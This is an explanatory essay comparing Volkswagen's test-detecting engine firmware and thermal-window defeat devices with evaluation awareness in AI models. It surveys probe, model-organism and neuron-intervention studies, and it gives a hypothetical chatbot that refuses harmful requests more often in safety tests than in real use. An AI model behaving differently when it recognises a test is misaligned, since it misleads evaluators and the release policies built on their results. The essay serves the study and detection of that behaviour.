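# Proving that a system behaves differently under test: emissions software compared with trained AI models

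## What a defeat device is, what evaluation awareness is, and what has to be proved

A defeat device is a feature of a vehicle's design that weakens the vehicle's emission controls in normal driving, with a few legal exceptions. The term is best known from the Volkswagen affair of 2015, in which engine software recognised the official emissions test. Evaluation awareness, a newer term from artificial intelligence (AI) research, means a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, might refuse a dangerous request in a safety test and then grant the same request to a customer. Test-sensitive behaviour is a neutral term for behaviour that differs because a system, whether a car or a model, is under test or appears to be.

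Cars and AI models both reach the public partly because of test results. A car maker cannot lawfully sell a vehicle in the United States without a valid certificate of conformity. AI has no equally settled requirement, but leading developers have adopted policies under which a dangerous result on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) triggers extra safeguards or limits on release, as Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues note in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). If models behave differently outside tests, those policies rely on misleading results. The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* concludes that AI governance in general will have this problem unless developers and regulators take countermeasures.

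### Defeat devices in law

US and EU law both define defeat devices and ban them. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2016) compared the two definitions and found the wording nearly identical. In plain terms, a defeat device is a part of the car that senses how the car is running (its speed, say, or a temperature) and turns down the emission controls in conditions an ordinary driver would expect to meet.

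The ban applies to a car's design rather than to how much it pollutes. A car that pollutes more on the road than in the laboratory is suspicious, but hills, cold mornings and heavy loads also raise emissions, and none of them is part of the car. The definition doesn't require the car to detect a test, so a control that switches off below a certain temperature can qualify. Even with a written definition, ICCT's *Defeat device testing in the EU* describes conclusive proof that a vehicle has such a device as "really difficult".

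The US ban comes from the Clean Air Act. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's summary, *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations*, the Act forbids anyone to make, sell or install a device that "intentionally circumvents" emission standards. It's easy to see what "intentionally" means when a programmer writes a test-detecting routine, but much less clear what it would mean for a model whose developer never wrote one.

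### Firmware and weights

Firmware is the program stored in a device's controller, which in a car is the engine control unit. People write it as instructions, such as to read a sensor, compare the value with a threshold and open a valve. Someone who has the code can trace how a sensor reading leads to a valve opening, though this may take a long time. US regulators rely on this: a federal rule reproduced by J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, requires manufacturers to explain their on-board computer algorithms and design strategies for operation both during and outside the official test. Manufacturers can comply because their own or their suppliers' engineers wrote the algorithms.

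An AI model has no such instructions for its behaviour. It consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that determine what the model does with a given input. During training, a computer runs the model on huge amounts of text and other tasks, and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the output scores better. The developer chooses the data and the scoring, but not the weights themselves. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

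Nobody can yet read a model's weights from end to end the way an engineer reads a program, but researchers can sometimes find and alter a concept in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while running. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a model was about to finish a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activations for that concept, the model ended the line with "habit". Anthropic also reported that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that understanding even that fraction took hours of human work for a prompt of a few dozen words.

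A model's output also usually involves chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one, which is called sampling. The same prompt can therefore yield a refusal one time and a full answer the next. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the software always take the most probable token, but the output can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round when they add numbers, so the order of addition matters. For example, a computer can evaluate (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 as 0 but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) as 0.1. A commercial service processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so one customer's answer can depend on how busy the service is. Thinking Machines shows that engineers can remove this variation,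 but nearly all services still have it.

Engine firmware that receives the same readings in the same state should produce the same commands, so one well-documented run can be strong evidence. One run of a model shows very little, because the same input can produce different outputs. The investigator needs to run the model many times under each condition, measure how often the behavior occurs in each, and test whether the two rates differ by more than chance would produce.

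### Why evaluation awareness comes in degrees

In this field, "recognition" means that something in the model's text or activations distinguishes tests from ordinary use. It does not imply consciousness or intent. Researchers look for recognition in several ways. They can read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers, and count the runs that mention a test. They can ask the model directly, although Nguyen and colleagues warn that a question about testing may itself suggest the idea of a test. Or they can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as its input.

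These measures do not agree very well. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared two of them, a probe of the model's activations and a grade of its text output, on six models whose weights are public. The probe was the average difference in activations across 16 pairs of prompts, each pair presenting the same task once as coming from a real user and once as coming from an AI evaluator. At the best layer of every model, it separated benchmark prompts from real users' prompts with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another model graded the text output from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the tested model adapts its strategy to the test), and at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs got a 0. Prompt by prompt, the probe's score and the grade were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation below 0.19 for every model. The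 correlation may be weak partly because the grades varied so little. Still, for four of the six models, a randomly chosen direction in the activations did better than the probe.

Recognition also varies from prompt to prompt within one model. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add a "§" sign to its answer whenever it takes a prompt for an evaluation. (A model organism is a model trained to have a known trait so that researchers can study it.) When the prompt contained no statement about whether a test was under way, the sign appeared in 99.7 percent of answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and in 5.0 percent of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The HarmBench figure rose to 94.3 percent when the researchers added a statement that the interaction was an evaluation,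 so it would be odd to call this model simply "aware" or "unaware" of tests.

These measures may also detect format rather than evaluation awareness, since a classifier that had learned only to spot multiple-choice layout would score well on most benchmarks. Devbunova's *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates the two by including tests in casual wording and ordinary requests in benchmark wording. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) first asked 37 models to sort ordinary transcripts into tests and real use. On these transcripts, 24 of the models beat chance, and the best scored 0.714, against 0.819 for people. The researchers then tested 32 models on prompts like Devbunova's, and several that had done well dropped sharply. Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, about chance, so its earlier success had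 apparently depended on format. A claim about evaluation awareness therefore needs to specify the measure and the prompts.

### Four propositions

To show that a system behaves differently *because* it is under test, and that somebody must answer for it, takes four separate propositions:

1. Recognition: the system recognises a test.
2. Behavioural gap: its behaviour differs between test and use.
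3. Causation: the recognition causes the difference.
4. Legal responsibility: someone is legally answerable for it.

A hypothetical chatbot refuses 90 of 100 dangerous requests in a safety test, and in 40 of those runs its chain of thought mentions that this may be a test. In real use it refuses only 70 of 100. This is decent evidence that it recognises tests and that it behaves differently in them. But if the testers wrote blunt requests while real users wrapped theirs in plausible stories, the gap could be just as wide in a model that doesn't recognise tests at all, because blunt requests are easier to refuse. If researchers match the wording, find the same gap, and see it close when they suppress the internal signal for "this is a test", they have much stronger evidence that recognition causes the gap. They still haven't established whether the developer knew, whether it had a duty to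 find out, or whether any law forbids the result.

Real experiments have the same problem. Nayan and colleagues gave harmful requests to 35 models under different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of plain requests, 13.2 percent of requests with a notice that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2 percent of requests with a notice that the situation was real. The two opposite notices had nearly the same effect, so perhaps any solemn preface makes these models more cautious, whether or not it mentions grading. Recognising a test can also have very little effect. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht and others in which adding or removing statements about a test had at most small effects on the answers of open models.

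Even direct intervention in a model's activations can mislead. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, looked for neurons whose activity differs when a model writes about being tested, and held 5,000 of them at their ordinary average. Mentions of a test almost disappeared, and one model, QwQ-32B, also refused fewer harmful requests. But refusals also fell in runs with no mention of a test, and the text of such mentions explained only 4 to 10 percent of the drop. The same neurons also contributed directly to refusal. When the researchers left that contribution in place, about half of the lost refusals came back while the mentions stayed suppressed. An investigator who had seen only the first result would have concluded that the model had been refusing because it recognised a test, when much of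 the drop came from interfering with refusal itself.

This chain is much shorter for firmware. If an engineer finds an instruction that checks for test conditions and switches the emission controls accordingly, that one piece of code is evidence of both recognition and causation, and it shows that a person or a company put it there. For a model, each proposition needs its own evidence. Ferrara's *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, still proposes applying the legal term to models. Whether the law could do the same depends a good deal on who has to prove what.

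### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof is the duty to prove a fact. It usually falls on the party making the accusation, but a rule can shift it. Under one US regulation, as reproduced by J. J. Keller, a vehicle that exceeds set limits for certain pollutants in tests at intermediate temperatures is presumed to have a defeat device unless the manufacturer provides evidence to the contrary, so the regulator doesn't have to find the code. A vehicle that exceeds a limit for carbon monoxide counts as having a defeat device without further investigation.

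The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker must be. Most civil cases require proof that a claim is more likely than not to be true, a standard lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence or, in Australia for example, the balance of probabilities. The US Courts' glossary, reproduced in Public.Law's *standard of proof*, describes it as "50 percent plus". Some civil claims, particularly those involving fraud, need "clear and convincing" evidence, according to EBSCO's *Standards of proof*. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *1.7 Burden of Proof*, such evidence must leave jurors with a firm belief that the claim is highly probable. Criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, the strictest of the three standards.

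Courts that review a regulator's decision often apply a looser test. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, judges normally ask whether substantial evidence supports the agency's factual finding, or whether the finding was arbitrary, rather than finding the facts afresh. A reasonable finding stands even if the judges would have reached a different one. This deference does not extend to the meaning of a statute, which US judges have decided for themselves since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*.

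All of these rules developed around evidence that people could read or measure and then argue about, such as documents, witnesses, exhaust readings and, eventually, code. The evidence about an AI model consists of how often it says it is being tested, how much its behavior differs between test and use, and what happens when researchers alter its activations. Each of these measurements has its own error rate. How far can such evidence establish the four propositions, and what standard of proof could a regulator or court reasonably apply to it?

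## Volkswagen: finding the test-detecting code in the firmware

The evidence against Volkswagen also began with measurements, and the evidence from the code came later. The ICCT wanted to know how much diesel cars of European design emit on American roads, so it hired engineers at West Virginia University for a small project to measure their emissions. According to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers, the award was about $69,387, a little over a third of the budget the team had proposed.

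### Three cars on the road

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, May 2014) reported the results of road tests on three diesel cars. The engineers were mainly interested in nitrogen oxides (NOx), pollutants that harm health and that diesel engines produce in quantity. They put portable gas analysers in the cars and drove them over five Californian routes, which included highways, city streets and a mountain road. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State.

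Two of the cars also went through the official US test at the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator. In this test, the car stays in place while its wheels turn on a set of rollers called a dynamometer. The engineers referred to the cars only by letters, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two with the highest emissions as Volkswagens.

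| Car | NOx control | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the limit | NOx in the laboratory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | NOx trap | 15 to 35 | 0.022 g/km |
| B (Volkswagen) | Urea injection | 5 to 20 | 0.016 g/km |
| C | Urea injection | At or below 1, but about 10 on the mountain route | Not tested |

In the laboratory, both Volkswagens emitted well below the NOx limit of about 0.043 grams per kilometre. On the road, Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre as it had in the laboratory.

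Some innocent explanations were easy to dismiss. The engineers had checked all three cars for fault codes and found none, which counted against a malfunction. The road tests began with warm engines, while the laboratory test included a cold start. Because cold engines emit more NOx, this difference should have made the road figures lower. Car A emitted 19 to 90 percent more NOx when it was burning soot out of its particulate filter, but that was too small an increase to explain an excess that was at least fifteenfold.

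Hills were harder to rule out as an explanation, because all the cars did worst on the mountain road and Car B even met the limit on flat stretches of highway with the cruise control on. Car C drove the same routes and mostly stayed within the limit, but it gives only a rough comparison because it was a single car from another manufacturer. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three vehicles, and their summary doesn't suggest that any of the cars detected the test. They had good evidence that two of the cars behaved differently on the road than in the test, but they didn't yet know why.

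### The admission

According to the EPA's later notice of violation, Volkswagen spent the following year blaming the high emissions on various technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. It recalled cars in December 2014 to address these, but CARB retested the cars and found only a limited improvement. None of the company's explanations accounted for the results. The two agencies then told Volkswagen they would not certify its 2016 diesels until they had an adequate explanation.

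In September 2015 they got one. Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained defeat devices and disclosed that they had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. (A calibration is the set of numbers that tunes the engine software for a particular car.)

The EPA's notice, issued on 18 September, covered 2.0-litre diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, which emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount (EPA, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). Nearly half a million cars were affected (Yacobucci, 2015, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*). According to the notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the engine's running time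 and the air pressure, inputs that "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". A week after issuing the notice, the EPA announced that it would screen for defeat devices in its own compliance testing.

Road data from three cars was enough to make the regulators question Volkswagen. They had to get the explanation from the company, which knew what its software did, and they got it because they could refuse to certify its cars.

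### How the software recognised a test

Independent analysis of the code followed the admission. In December 2015 Felix Domke, an embedded software developer, presented his findings at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. He had reverse-engineered the software of his own Volkswagen, according to Hackaday's *32C3 Dieselgate Inside the VW's ECU* (2015). In *The exhaust emissions scandal ("Dieselgate")*, Domke stressed that he had paid for the work himself. He then joined computer scientists from Ruhr University Bochum and the University of California San Diego on a much larger study, published in 2017.

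For *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues got firmware from two kinds of sources. Volkswagen runs a portal that supplies official firmware updates to repair shops. Car enthusiasts who retune their engines also trade firmware files online, along with internal documents from Bosch, which supplied the engine control units, that contain block diagrams of what each part of the software does. The researchers couldn't be certain that files from such sources were authentic, but they checked that the diagrams of key parts, including the test detection, matched the code in the firmware.

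The software stores the result of its test detection in a single variable, with 1 for test mode and 0 for normal driving. Bosch's documents call this variable the "customer-specific acoustic condition", where the customer is Volkswagen. Contag and colleagues believe, based on the name and the earliest uses, that it was originally meant to alter fuel injection.

When the engine starts, the software checks the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil, and sets the variable to 1 if they all fall within stored limits. In one version the temperature limits ran from −50 to 140 °C, so almost any car would qualify. Several events can then reset the variable to 0, such as a set time passing after the driver first presses the accelerator beyond a certain point.

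The most elaborate check first appears in firmware from May 2007. It relies on the fact that official tests are public and prescribe the car's speed at every moment. The main US city test, called FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km. If you know the speed at every moment you can work out how far the car should have travelled after 100 seconds, or 500, or 1,000. The software therefore doesn't need to compare speeds. It starts a clock when the car first exceeds a certain speed, and it tracks the distance driven. For each stored test profile it has two curves, which give the smallest and largest distance, d_lower and d_upper, that fit the test at time t. The car still matches the profile as long as its actual distance d satisfies

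d_lower(t) ≤ d ≤ d_upper(t).

Suppose a driver pulls onto a motorway and covers 10 km in the first five minutes. This is far more than the city test allows by then, so the software rules out that test's profile, and it stays ruled out even if the driver later slows down. Once every stored profile has been ruled out, the software sets the variable to 0.

The software therefore treats every trip as a test until the driving rules that out. This design makes sense because mistaking an ordinary trip for a test only makes the car run cleaner than it needs to for a while, whereas mistaking a test for an ordinary trip may make the car fail, and the manufacturer then can't sell it. Contag and colleagues note that such a detector can be quite inaccurate as long as its only errors are mistaking ordinary trips for tests.

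The variable feeds into many parts of the engine software, where it selects between two sets of numbers. One of its most important effects is on exhaust gas recirculation, which sends some of the exhaust back into the engine. More recirculation reduces NOx but produces more soot, which fills up the particulate filter. New York's attorney general alleged that, with that much recirculation in normal use, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles, when the law required 120,000. The software let Volkswagen avoid most of this problem outside the laboratory.

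Volkswagen also kept refining the detector. The oldest documents, from 2005 and 2006, show no stored profiles. Later versions had five, then seven, then ten. Passat firmware that apparently dates from 3 December 2014, when CARB was already investigating Volkswagen, added the steering wheel to the check. Nobody needs to steer on a dynamometer, so if the wheel stayed more than 20 degrees off centre for a second, the software ruled out the last three profiles. These were much looser than the older ones, and one fitted ten official tests. Without the steering check, a profile that loose would presumably have kept many cars in test mode on ordinary roads.

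### Searching hundreds of firmware versions

Reading one version by hand takes an expert a long time, so Contag and colleagues wrote a program, CurveDiff, to search for the same mechanism automatically. It uses static analysis, which means that it examines the code without running it. (The researchers had no easy way to run engine firmware outside a car.)

CurveDiff relies on a standard function in Bosch's software that looks up a value on a stored curve. Engine software often uses this function for harmless purposes, so a single lookup doesn't prove that the code is a defeat device. CurveDiff searches for pairs of lookups that use the same input, which in a defeat device is the time, but different curves. The software must also combine the two results in one range check, for example to see whether a distance lies between them.

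When CurveDiff finds such a pair, it extracts the curves and compares them with the published test schedules, which it first converts from speed to distance. It ignores the last 10 percent of each test because some versions switch out of test mode shortly before the end, when the extra emissions would barely affect the results.

The researchers ran CurveDiff on 963 firmware images, each a complete copy of a control unit's program. It finished analysing 924 of them (the paper's introduction gives 926), typically in under two minutes each. In 406 of these, or 44 percent, it found what Contag and colleagues call a potential defeat device, and in 333 of those at least one test profile was active. The other 73 contained the checking code, but with the curves set so that no trip could match them.

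Each image is a version of the software that could run in a few cars or a great many, and the 333 images weren't a random sample of Volkswagen's firmware. The 44 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of the share of Volkswagen's cars with a defeat device.

Code that recognises a test doesn't necessarily act on it, so the researchers used a separate automatic check to see whether the variable could affect exhaust gas recirculation. It could in at least 268 of the 406 images, and in 247 of those they confirmed that it changed the settings. The rest may well alter the engine in other ways, such as through fuel injection, but the study didn't confirm this automatically. Some of the images with matching curves date from 2016, after the scandal broke, and Contag and colleagues caution that further conditions may affect whether the device operates.

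The researchers checked some results by hand, but the paper gives no rate of false alarms or missed devices. A false alarm seems unlikely when two curves closely follow a published emissions test, since it's hard to think of another reason for them to be there. Missed devices are a more serious problem, and the paper describes one that CurveDiff could not have found.

### A timer in the Fiat 500X

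In February 2016 Fiat Chrysler stated that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. A week later Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German environmental group, accused the company of exceeding emissions limits with the Fiat 500X. Contag and colleagues examined the car's firmware and found a timer, but no test curves or acoustic condition.

The 500X has a NOx trap, which stores the pollutant for up to a few minutes and then has to purge itself, burning extra fuel. The software contains two sets of rules for when to purge, which Bosch's documents label "real driving" and "homologation", meaning official approval of a car for sale. The homologation rules can start a purge only during the first 1,600 seconds (about 27 minutes) after the engine starts, and only until the car has used 1.3 litres of fuel. Once either limit is reached, only the real driving rules apply, and the trap purges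 less often.

The European test at the time lasted about 20 minutes, so a car would finish it before the timer ran out. A car on a short trip to the shops would be treated the same way. The software relies on the manufacturer knowing how long tests last, rather than recognising a test as Volkswagen's does. The timer alone might have had an innocent technical purpose, but that is hard to believe, largely because the documentation uses the word "homologation". When the study came out, Fiat Chrysler had not acknowledged that the car had a defeat device.

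### What the code gives a court

An expert who has the code can quote the exact condition that determines the engine's behaviour, such as 20 degrees of steering for one second. An expert for the other side can check for that condition in the same firmware image, identified by its part number and revision. Both can work out what happens when a single input changes. For example, the variable stays at 1 while a car on the rollers keeps to the official schedule, but if the car drives far enough ahead of the schedule, the variable goes to 0 and the engine uses the other settings. An investigator can test this prediction by measuring a real car's exhaust in both cases.

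The code shows that the software recognises a test and changes the car's behaviour as a result, but not how many grams of NOx the car emits. The difference between emissions in the test and on the road still has to be established by measurements like those in West Virginia's study.

Evidence this specific left Volkswagen little to dispute. About 91,000 owners and lessees sued the company in England, leading to the High Court of Justice's judgment in *The VW NOx Emissions Group Litigation* (2020). By then, the two sides had agreed on a technical document that listed the conditions for switching between the modes. Volkswagen admitted that its software could identify the parameters of the European test and used one mode within them and another outside them. Domke had written an expert report for the owners, and Volkswagen didn't ask to cross-examine him. The company had also offered owners a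 settings change that removed the function and took about 30 minutes at a garage. The judge had mostly legal questions left to decide, and he ruled that the software was a defeat device.

Code has limits as evidence, though. Contag and colleagues designed CurveDiff to find devices like Volkswagen's, which they already understood. It would miss Fiat's timer, and they say it may also miss a device whose logic is spread across several functions. A manufacturer that had read their paper could presumably avoid using test curves.

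An expert also needs the calibration data to tell whether a car's test-detecting code is active. As far as Contag and colleagues could tell, Bosch wrote all of the software, and the carmakers only set the numbers in it. Two cars can therefore contain identical test-detecting code that is active in one and switched off in the other.

The evidence from the firmware then has to be explained to a judge. One of the Bosch documents that Contag and colleagues used is 8,771 pages long, and the variables have abbreviated names such as "InjCrv_stNsCharCor". Domke has spent much of the past decade on such work, including for the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA), Germany's vehicle regulator, according to Deutsche Umwelthilfe (2021). In December 2025 he gave another talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, with Karsten Burger, who works as an expert for courts. According to the talk's summary,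 the Chaos Computer Club's *10 years of Dieselgate* (2025), Domke reverse-engineered the software of dozens of engine control units and looked for "interesting logic", which a court "more often than not" considered a defeat device.

This is Domke's own account, and it concerns logic that had already caught his attention, so it doesn't show how often code analysis succeeds in general. Burger discussed how hard it is to write a report that will stand up in court about software that its makers never meant the public to understand. Both men reject the idea that engine controllers are black boxes: "they are just machines running software".

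### Who knew

Even a perfect reading of the firmware doesn't show who at Volkswagen knew about the device. Bosch supplied the code and employees at Volkswagen chose the numbers, but a court can't learn from either what those employees told their superiors. The purpose of the device is easier to infer. In the English case, Volkswagen's lawyers explained that certain engineers had struggled to meet the European NOx limit in time. The judge called it "the obvious truth" that the software was there to get the cars through the test.

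American prosecutors proved knowledge mostly through admissions. James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, pleaded guilty and admitted that he and others knew the company's "clean diesel" claims were false, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen Engineer Pleads Guilty for His Role in Conspiracy*. In March 2007, Liang attended meetings where his colleagues described the cars' emission controls to the EPA and CARB in detail but deliberately left out the planned defeat device. This is strong evidence of intent that firmware analysis could not have produced.

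Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists obstruction of justice among the charges, because employees had destroyed documents about the scheme. In its plea agreement, the company accepted the prosecutors' statement of facts as true and took responsibility for its employees' acts. DW's *Volkswagen admits guilt in US criminal charges* (2017) reported that the US authorities also announced charges against six executives. Because the company pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether the code and the emissions data proved its intent beyond reasonable doubt.

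Cases against individuals took much longer in Germany. A fraud trial in Braunschweig was still under way in January 2025, according to CarSifu's *Dieselgate* (2025), a report by the news agency DPA. That May, the court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison.

German prosecutors had already fined Volkswagen €1 billion and its subsidiary Audi €800 million in 2018 for failing in their duty to supervise, according to the High Court of Justice's judgment. The prosecutors did not have to prove fraud, because a company can breach that duty even if its directors never knew what was in the code.

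## Temperature-dependent emission controls: defeat devices that recognise no test

Volkswagen's software detected the official test. Other diesel cars pollute more on the road because their software turns down the emission controls when the air is too cold or too warm, whether or not the car is being tested. The European test was then run at 20 to 30 °C, so a car whose controls work fully only in mild weather does well in the test but pollutes more in a northern winter. Courts have spent years considering whether this counts as a defeat device. Their answers also matter for AI models, whose behaviour tends to change gradually with context too.

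### The wording of the two definitions

US rules define a defeat device as a type of "auxiliary emission control device". The Code of Federal Regulations uses that term for any element of a car's design that senses temperature, speed, gear or any other parameter "for the purpose of activating, modulating, delaying, or deactivating" some part of the emission controls. An engine needs many of these devices, and most are lawful. One becomes a defeat device if it makes the emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect in normal use.

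A device does not count as a defeat device if the official test substantially includes the conditions in which it acts, since any loss of effectiveness would then show up in the test result. Nor does it count if the vehicle needs it to prevent damage or an accident, or if it does only what starting the engine requires. A newer exception covers emergency vehicles. An older definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2004), applied only to "normal urban" driving, so it could have missed a device that acted only on country roads.

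The EU put both steps into one sentence, Article 3(10) of Regulation 715/2007. In *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, an English judgment on diesel cars, Cockerill (2026) calls that sentence "less than helpfully" drafted. Article 5(2) bans defeat devices and lists the exceptions. Exception (a) applies where the need for the device is justified by protecting the engine against damage or accident "and for safe operation of the vehicle". Exception (b) covers engine starting, and exception (c) covers conditions that the test procedures substantially include.

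Neither definition mentions detecting a test, although American drafters had such wording available. An older rule for off-road engines, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defeat devices*, covered any design element that "senses operation outside normal emission test conditions" and reduces emission control. It also covered devices that reduce control in normal use, whatever they sense.

Intent is harder, because both definitions contain the word "purpose". On a plain reading, the purpose need only be to change how the emission controls work. An engineer who programs a valve to close below 15 °C has that purpose, even if they never thought about the test. On a narrower reading, the purpose must be to make the controls work better in the test than outside it. A temperature threshold could be a defeat device under the first reading and lawful under the second, and European and English judges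 have adopted different readings.

### How a thermal window works

Exhaust gas recirculation, which Volkswagen's software also adjusted, reduces NOx because exhaust is low in oxygen and makes the fuel burn at a lower temperature. It also produces extra soot, which fills up the particulate filter and, together with a sticky lacquer, builds up in the valve, the cooler and the pipes. A valve that sticks open can eventually make the engine hesitate or stall. Condensation adds to the deposits, and in some systems water can freeze in cold weather. Manufacturers therefore programmed many engines to recirculate less exhaust outside a temperature range that engineers and lawyers call the thermal window.

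One Volkswagen design that came before the EU's Court of Justice recirculated exhaust normally between 15 and 33 °C, at altitudes below 1,000 metres. Outside that temperature range, the recirculation rate fell linearly to zero over the next 10 degrees, so the engine would recirculate half the normal amount at 10 °C and none at 5 °C. The cases came from Austria, where many people spend months driving to work at temperatures near or below 5 °C.

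Software like this does not need to detect whether a test is under way. At 22 °C it treats a car the same way on the road as on the rollers. Emissions differ because the test conditions fall inside the temperature window and much real driving falls outside it.

The manufacturer also decides where the window ends. In the English case, the original software of one Mercedes E-Class cut recirculation below 15 °C when the engine was bypassing its exhaust cooler. The updated version did so only below 0 °C. A change this large is a reason to doubt that the engine ever needed the original setting, but not proof, because the manufacturer may have accepted more wear in exchange for lower emissions.

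### The Court of Justice

The Court of Justice first ruled on a device that did detect the test, in *CLCV* (case C-693/18, December 2020). The case arose from a French criminal investigation into engines whose software recognised the approval test and recirculated more exhaust during it. The Court held that such software was a defeat device, even if the better emission control also occurred occasionally in normal driving.

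The Court then held that protecting the engine from clogging and ageing cannot excuse such a device, because an engine gets dirty and wears out in ordinary use, whereas "damage" in the exception means something sudden and exceptional. Only an immediate risk of damage that creates a specific hazard while someone is driving can justify a defeat device.

In July 2022 the Court applied this to thermal windows. Buyers of Volkswagens had brought three cases in Austria: *GSMB Invest* (C-128/20), *Volkswagen* (C-134/20) and *Porsche Inter Auto* (C-145/20). The car in *Porsche Inter Auto* had received its thermal window in an update meant to remove Volkswagen's test-recognition software. The Court held that temperatures below 15 °C are normal in the EU. A thermal window that reduces emission controls below 15 °C therefore makes them less effective in normal use, and it meets the definition of a defeat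 device even though it detects nothing about the test.

The Court allowed the exception only if the device was strictly necessary to avoid an immediate hazard from a failing part of the recirculation system and no other technical solution was available when the car was approved. Even then, a device that has to operate for most of the year under normal driving conditions can't qualify, because the exception would apply more often than the ban.

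This last point makes the case much easier to prove, because a court needs only the temperature settings, which are in the calibration, and weather records. It doesn't have to work out what an engineer was thinking in 2008 or how much soot a valve can tolerate.

Two later rulings expanded who could bring such cases. *Deutsche Umwelthilfe* (C-873/19), from November 2022, allowed environmental groups to challenge the approval of cars with thermal windows. In March 2023, *QB v Mercedes-Benz Group* (C-100/21) held that the EU rules also protect individual buyers, who must have a right to compensation from the manufacturer if they suffer damage. Until then, many German buyers had lost their cases because they could not prove that the manufacturer had deliberately and immorally harmed them. In June 2023, Germany's Federal Court of Justice followed *QB*, ruling that negligence was enough and setting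 compensation at 5 to 15 percent of the purchase price.

### Who has to prove it

Buyers who sue a car maker start with little information about the design. US regulators are in an easier position because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* (2012) lets the EPA test a car on any driving cycle and in any conditions that could reasonably be expected in normal use. Manufacturers therefore can't assume that good results on the published test will satisfy the EPA.

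The EPA may also select a design for investigation. The manufacturer must then satisfy the agency that the design does not use strategies that "unnecessarily reduce emission control effectiveness" in normal driving, according to the text that J. J. Keller reproduces. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* for heavy vehicles puts the same burden on makers of trucks and truck engines.

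The word "unnecessarily" allows a thermal window that has a good engineering reason. The manufacturer has to supply that reason, which is sensible because it has the calibration, the test records and the engineers who chose the settings. The manufacturer loses if nobody can explain why a threshold is 15 °C and not 5 °C.

The US rules also contain a graded standard for temperature. Cold engines produce more carbon monoxide, so the limit is higher in the official cold test, at about −7 °C, than at ordinary test temperatures. An earlier version of the rule drew a straight line between the two limits as a guideline for temperatures in between. If the limits were 10 grams per mile in the cold and 4 at ordinary temperatures, the guideline halfway between the two temperatures would be 7. The EPA could investigate a car that emitted 8 there. A car that emitted 11 would exceed even the cold limit,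 and under the Code of Federal Regulations it would "automatically" count as having a defeat device.

This rule allows emissions to rise gradually as the air gets colder, but treats a much steeper rise as evidence against the manufacturer. It works because regulators had already decided what a reasonably designed car would emit at each temperature.

Europe has used emissions thresholds mainly to screen cars. In January 2017, the European Commission published guidance asking national authorities to retest cars under conditions that differ from the official test, and to look more closely at those whose emissions rose too far. After the 2022 rulings, the ICCT's *Reassessment of excess NOx from European diesel cars* (2023) used two thresholds, the lower for "suspicious" emissions and the higher for "extreme" ones. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, gave legal advice on the scope of the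 analysis.

Thresholds like these are useful for deciding which cars to examine, but a high reading doesn't show that the engine didn't need the setting that caused it. In the English litigation, both sides agreed that the cars did not have to meet the test's emission limits outside the test. To prove a breach, somebody must therefore show that a car has a defeat device, even if its emissions on the road are several times the limit.

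### The English group action

About 1.6 million people have joined the Pan-NOx litigation in England, which covers diesel cars from most large manufacturers. The trial on defeat devices ran from October to December 2025, with closing arguments in March 2026. It used 20 sample cars from Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. Lady Justice Cockerill gave judgment on 10 July 2026, and the manufacturers mostly won.

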